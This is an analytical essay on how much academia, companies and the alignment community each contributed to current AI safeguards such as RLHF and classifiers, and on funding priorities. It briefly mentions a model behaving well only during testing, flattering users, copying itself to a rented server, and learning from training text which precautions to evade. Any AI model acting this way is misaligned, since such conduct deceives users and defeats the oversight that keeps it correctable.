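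The same examples favour academia if the question is about current safeguards. TAMER is a precursor of RLHF, and adversarial training is a precursor of some jailbreak defences. No current safeguard implements either idea from 2019, though the one about mesa-optimisers is related to the concern that a model may behave well only during testing. Research can be very important for controlling future AGI and still contribute little to a chatbot's safeguards.

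The two men also disagreed about how well general research skills transfer to alignment. Leech assumed they transfer fairly well, while Shlegeris thought most academics who supervised safety research had little of value to say about long-term alignment. Leech's assumption has held up better for current safeguards. Researchers at Stanford developed DPO, and people trained in robustness and computer security now work on the companies' defences.

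A reader of *The role of academia in AI Safety* suggested dividing the work instead. The reader thought the alignment community was better at choosing problems and academics were better at solving problems that someone had already defined. By analogy, the alignment community should create something like the ImageNet Challenge, an image-recognition contest, and leave academics to build something like AlexNet, the neural network that won it in 2012.

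Another reader objected that mechanistic interpretability had been a well-defined problem for at least two years, yet Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress. The reader who had proposed the division replied by citing SHAP and LIME, two academic methods that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. RLHF doesn't fit the proposed division either, because academics defined the problem and built small systems, while researchers worried about advanced AI did much of the large-scale engineering.

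### Product needs drove adoption

The first argument for giving companies most of the credit is that nobody can sell a system if it behaves badly enough. In a passage Leech quoted in a reply, the researcher Ben Garfinkel imagined training a house-cleaning robot with a simple reward for removing dust. The robot might throw out dusty valuables, or rip apart a couch cushion to get at the dust inside. A developer would have to solve this alignment problem before it had a product to sell.

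One of Leech's readers faced the same pressure while introducing AI models into hospital radiology clinics. The team had to build extra models to detect unusual images and check that each scan showed the right body part in the right orientation. The reader argued that every major company deploying machine learning had similar problems and a strong commercial incentive to solve them. Google and Microsoft had both suffered public embarrassments, and the reader was fairly confident that they would put a lot of effort into aligning language models.

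Supporters of this answer also need to show that ideas were not the bottleneck. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in an interview recorded in December 2025 that his team had plenty of ideas and knew what it needed to do, but that putting them into practice was harder. Gemini is a single set of parameters that has to satisfy perhaps 100 requirements, such as speaking many languages and answering quickly. A change that improves safety may unexpectedly damage something else, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to update, which may help explain why companies rely on them so heavily.

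Shah considers company safety teams "probably the biggest force" in the technical work of making AI systems safe. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* supports him on scale, estimating that more than 500 people, mostly in companies' post-training teams, work on adjusting models by optimising their outputs, and that most of the industry funds such work. Leech, who helped produce the review, called this approach "iterative alignment" in its editorial, *AI in 2025* (2025). He described it as the world's main strategy in practice, and as a combination of techniques that everyone admits are individually weak.

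But commercial pressure also works against safeguards. Leech said users push companies to make models refuse less and flatter more. He reported that users still preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 in blind comparisons, and he thought the older model's flattery was part of the reason. Safeguards also cost money. OpenAI has said that checking outputs against its policies took up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. The company often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. A company that cared only about sales would probably have stopped at the safeguards its customers noticed.

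Customers didn't ask for some safeguards, such as tests of whether a model can copy itself to a rented server. Shah himself pointed out that DeepMind had an AGI safety team well before he joined, and didn't need to pay for one. A commercial need also doesn't supply a method. Hospitals needed antibiotics long before anyone discovered penicillin. Product needs are therefore a good explanation of why companies adopted RLHF and classifiers so widely, but a poor explanation of where those methods came from.

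### The question has no single answer

Some people reject the question itself, first because the labels overlap. The 500 or more people who tune models at companies could belong to industry by employer, to the alignment community by the subject of their work, or to academia by training. Even a head count requires such decisions. A reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* objected that it included Google DeepMind in a list of safety organisations but left out Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The author agreed to add more companies, and explained that the staff figures for non-technical organisations depended on guesses about what fraction of each one's staff worked on safety.

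Some work can be classified even though the alignment community has no sharp boundary. The first replication tests belong to that community under almost any definition of membership, while the Bradley–Terry formula falls outside it however membership is defined. The overlap between communities is a serious problem only when moving the boundary changes the answer, as it does for Constitutional AI, whose attribution depends on how one classifies Anthropic.

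The second reason is that the communities produced many safeguards jointly. One of Leech's readers distinguished research areas that can replace each other from areas that are useful only together. Debate and amplification are substitutes, so a developer could manage with one, but alignment and robustness are complements, because a model with good aims is still unsafe if anyone can trick it, and so is a robust model with bad aims. If two contributions are both essential, it makes little sense to ask which contributed more.

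Shapley shares can divide credit for joint work, but only if someone knows what each group would have produced alone and can value it all in a common unit. Leech, who had estimated the size of the whole field in 2020, wrote in *AI in 2025* that he wished he could give a number for the year's net change in safety, but couldn't. If nobody can measure the total for one year, a percentage for each community over twenty years would be false precision. This is a good argument against percentages, but a weaker one against ranking the contributors to one stage of one technique, which requires only a comparison.

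The last complaint is that a contest between two communities leaves out ethics and security researchers. Raji and Dobbe made a related criticism of *Concrete Problems*, which had left privacy and fairness to others. Some later surveys have similar omissions. Arb Research's review deliberately excludes misuse and automated cybersecurity, although it has a category for classifiers that block jailbreaks. Leech admitted in the editorial that he had never found his boundary around "technical safety" very convincing.

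These exclusions are reasonable in a guide for people who study AGI, but they would distort a division of credit for current safeguards, because blocking misuse is one of their main purposes. Adding the missing groups would correct this, and the accounting would be longer but still meaningful. For example, security engineers' part in red-teaming is easier to establish than either research community's part in data filtering.

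### Past credit and the next grant

A funder who knew exactly how much each community had contributed would still not know where to send the next grant, because the value of a grant depends on what a little more money would add rather than on everything the community has already produced.

Suppose, for example, that a community's output is the square root of its funding in millions of dollars. A community with $100 million has produced 10 units and one with $4 million has produced 2, so the richer community deserves five-sixths of the credit. Another $1 million would add about 0.05 units to the richer community's output, but about 0.24 to the poorer one's. Real research doesn't follow this exact rule, but in any field with diminishing returns, the community that has produced more can gain less from extra funding.

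Andrew Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* gives each area one score for how much it helps and separate scores for how neglected it is. Critch called these scores entirely subjective. One of the areas he scored is agent foundations, which is theoretical research on how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
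| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness to unfamiliar data | 1/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Agent foundations | 3/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |

Critch was judging help with existential risk, so the first column is weak evidence about chatbots. The other columns show why extra money can do less good as a field succeeds. Robustness research can more plausibly be credited with current safeguards than agent foundations can, but Critch expected it to have plenty of researchers by 2030 without help from concerned donors.

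One of Leech's readers made a similar forecast for academia as a whole. The reader thought general AI research had contributed significantly to alignment in the past, but expected its returns to diminish much faster than those of research aimed at alignment. A funder could therefore give academia most of the credit so far and still fund the alignment community. A funder might also credit the alignment community with RLHF but decide that it now has enough money, because Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

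Past success is also a limited guide because researchers change their minds about what works. Shah told Wiblin that two or three years earlier, people had liked the idea of adding alignment research to a model's pretraining data so that the model could help with it. By late 2025, he thought opinion had nearly reversed, because a model might learn from the added text to act like a malicious AI, or learn which precautions to evade.

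A good record is still useful evidence about a particular team, especially if the team proposes to do more of what it did well. In the discussion of *The role of academia in AI Safety*, Steven Byrnes suggested deciding case by case whether a project belonged at a university, a company or a nonprofit, or with an independent researcher. The post's author, who had argued for moving more of the field into academia, agreed.
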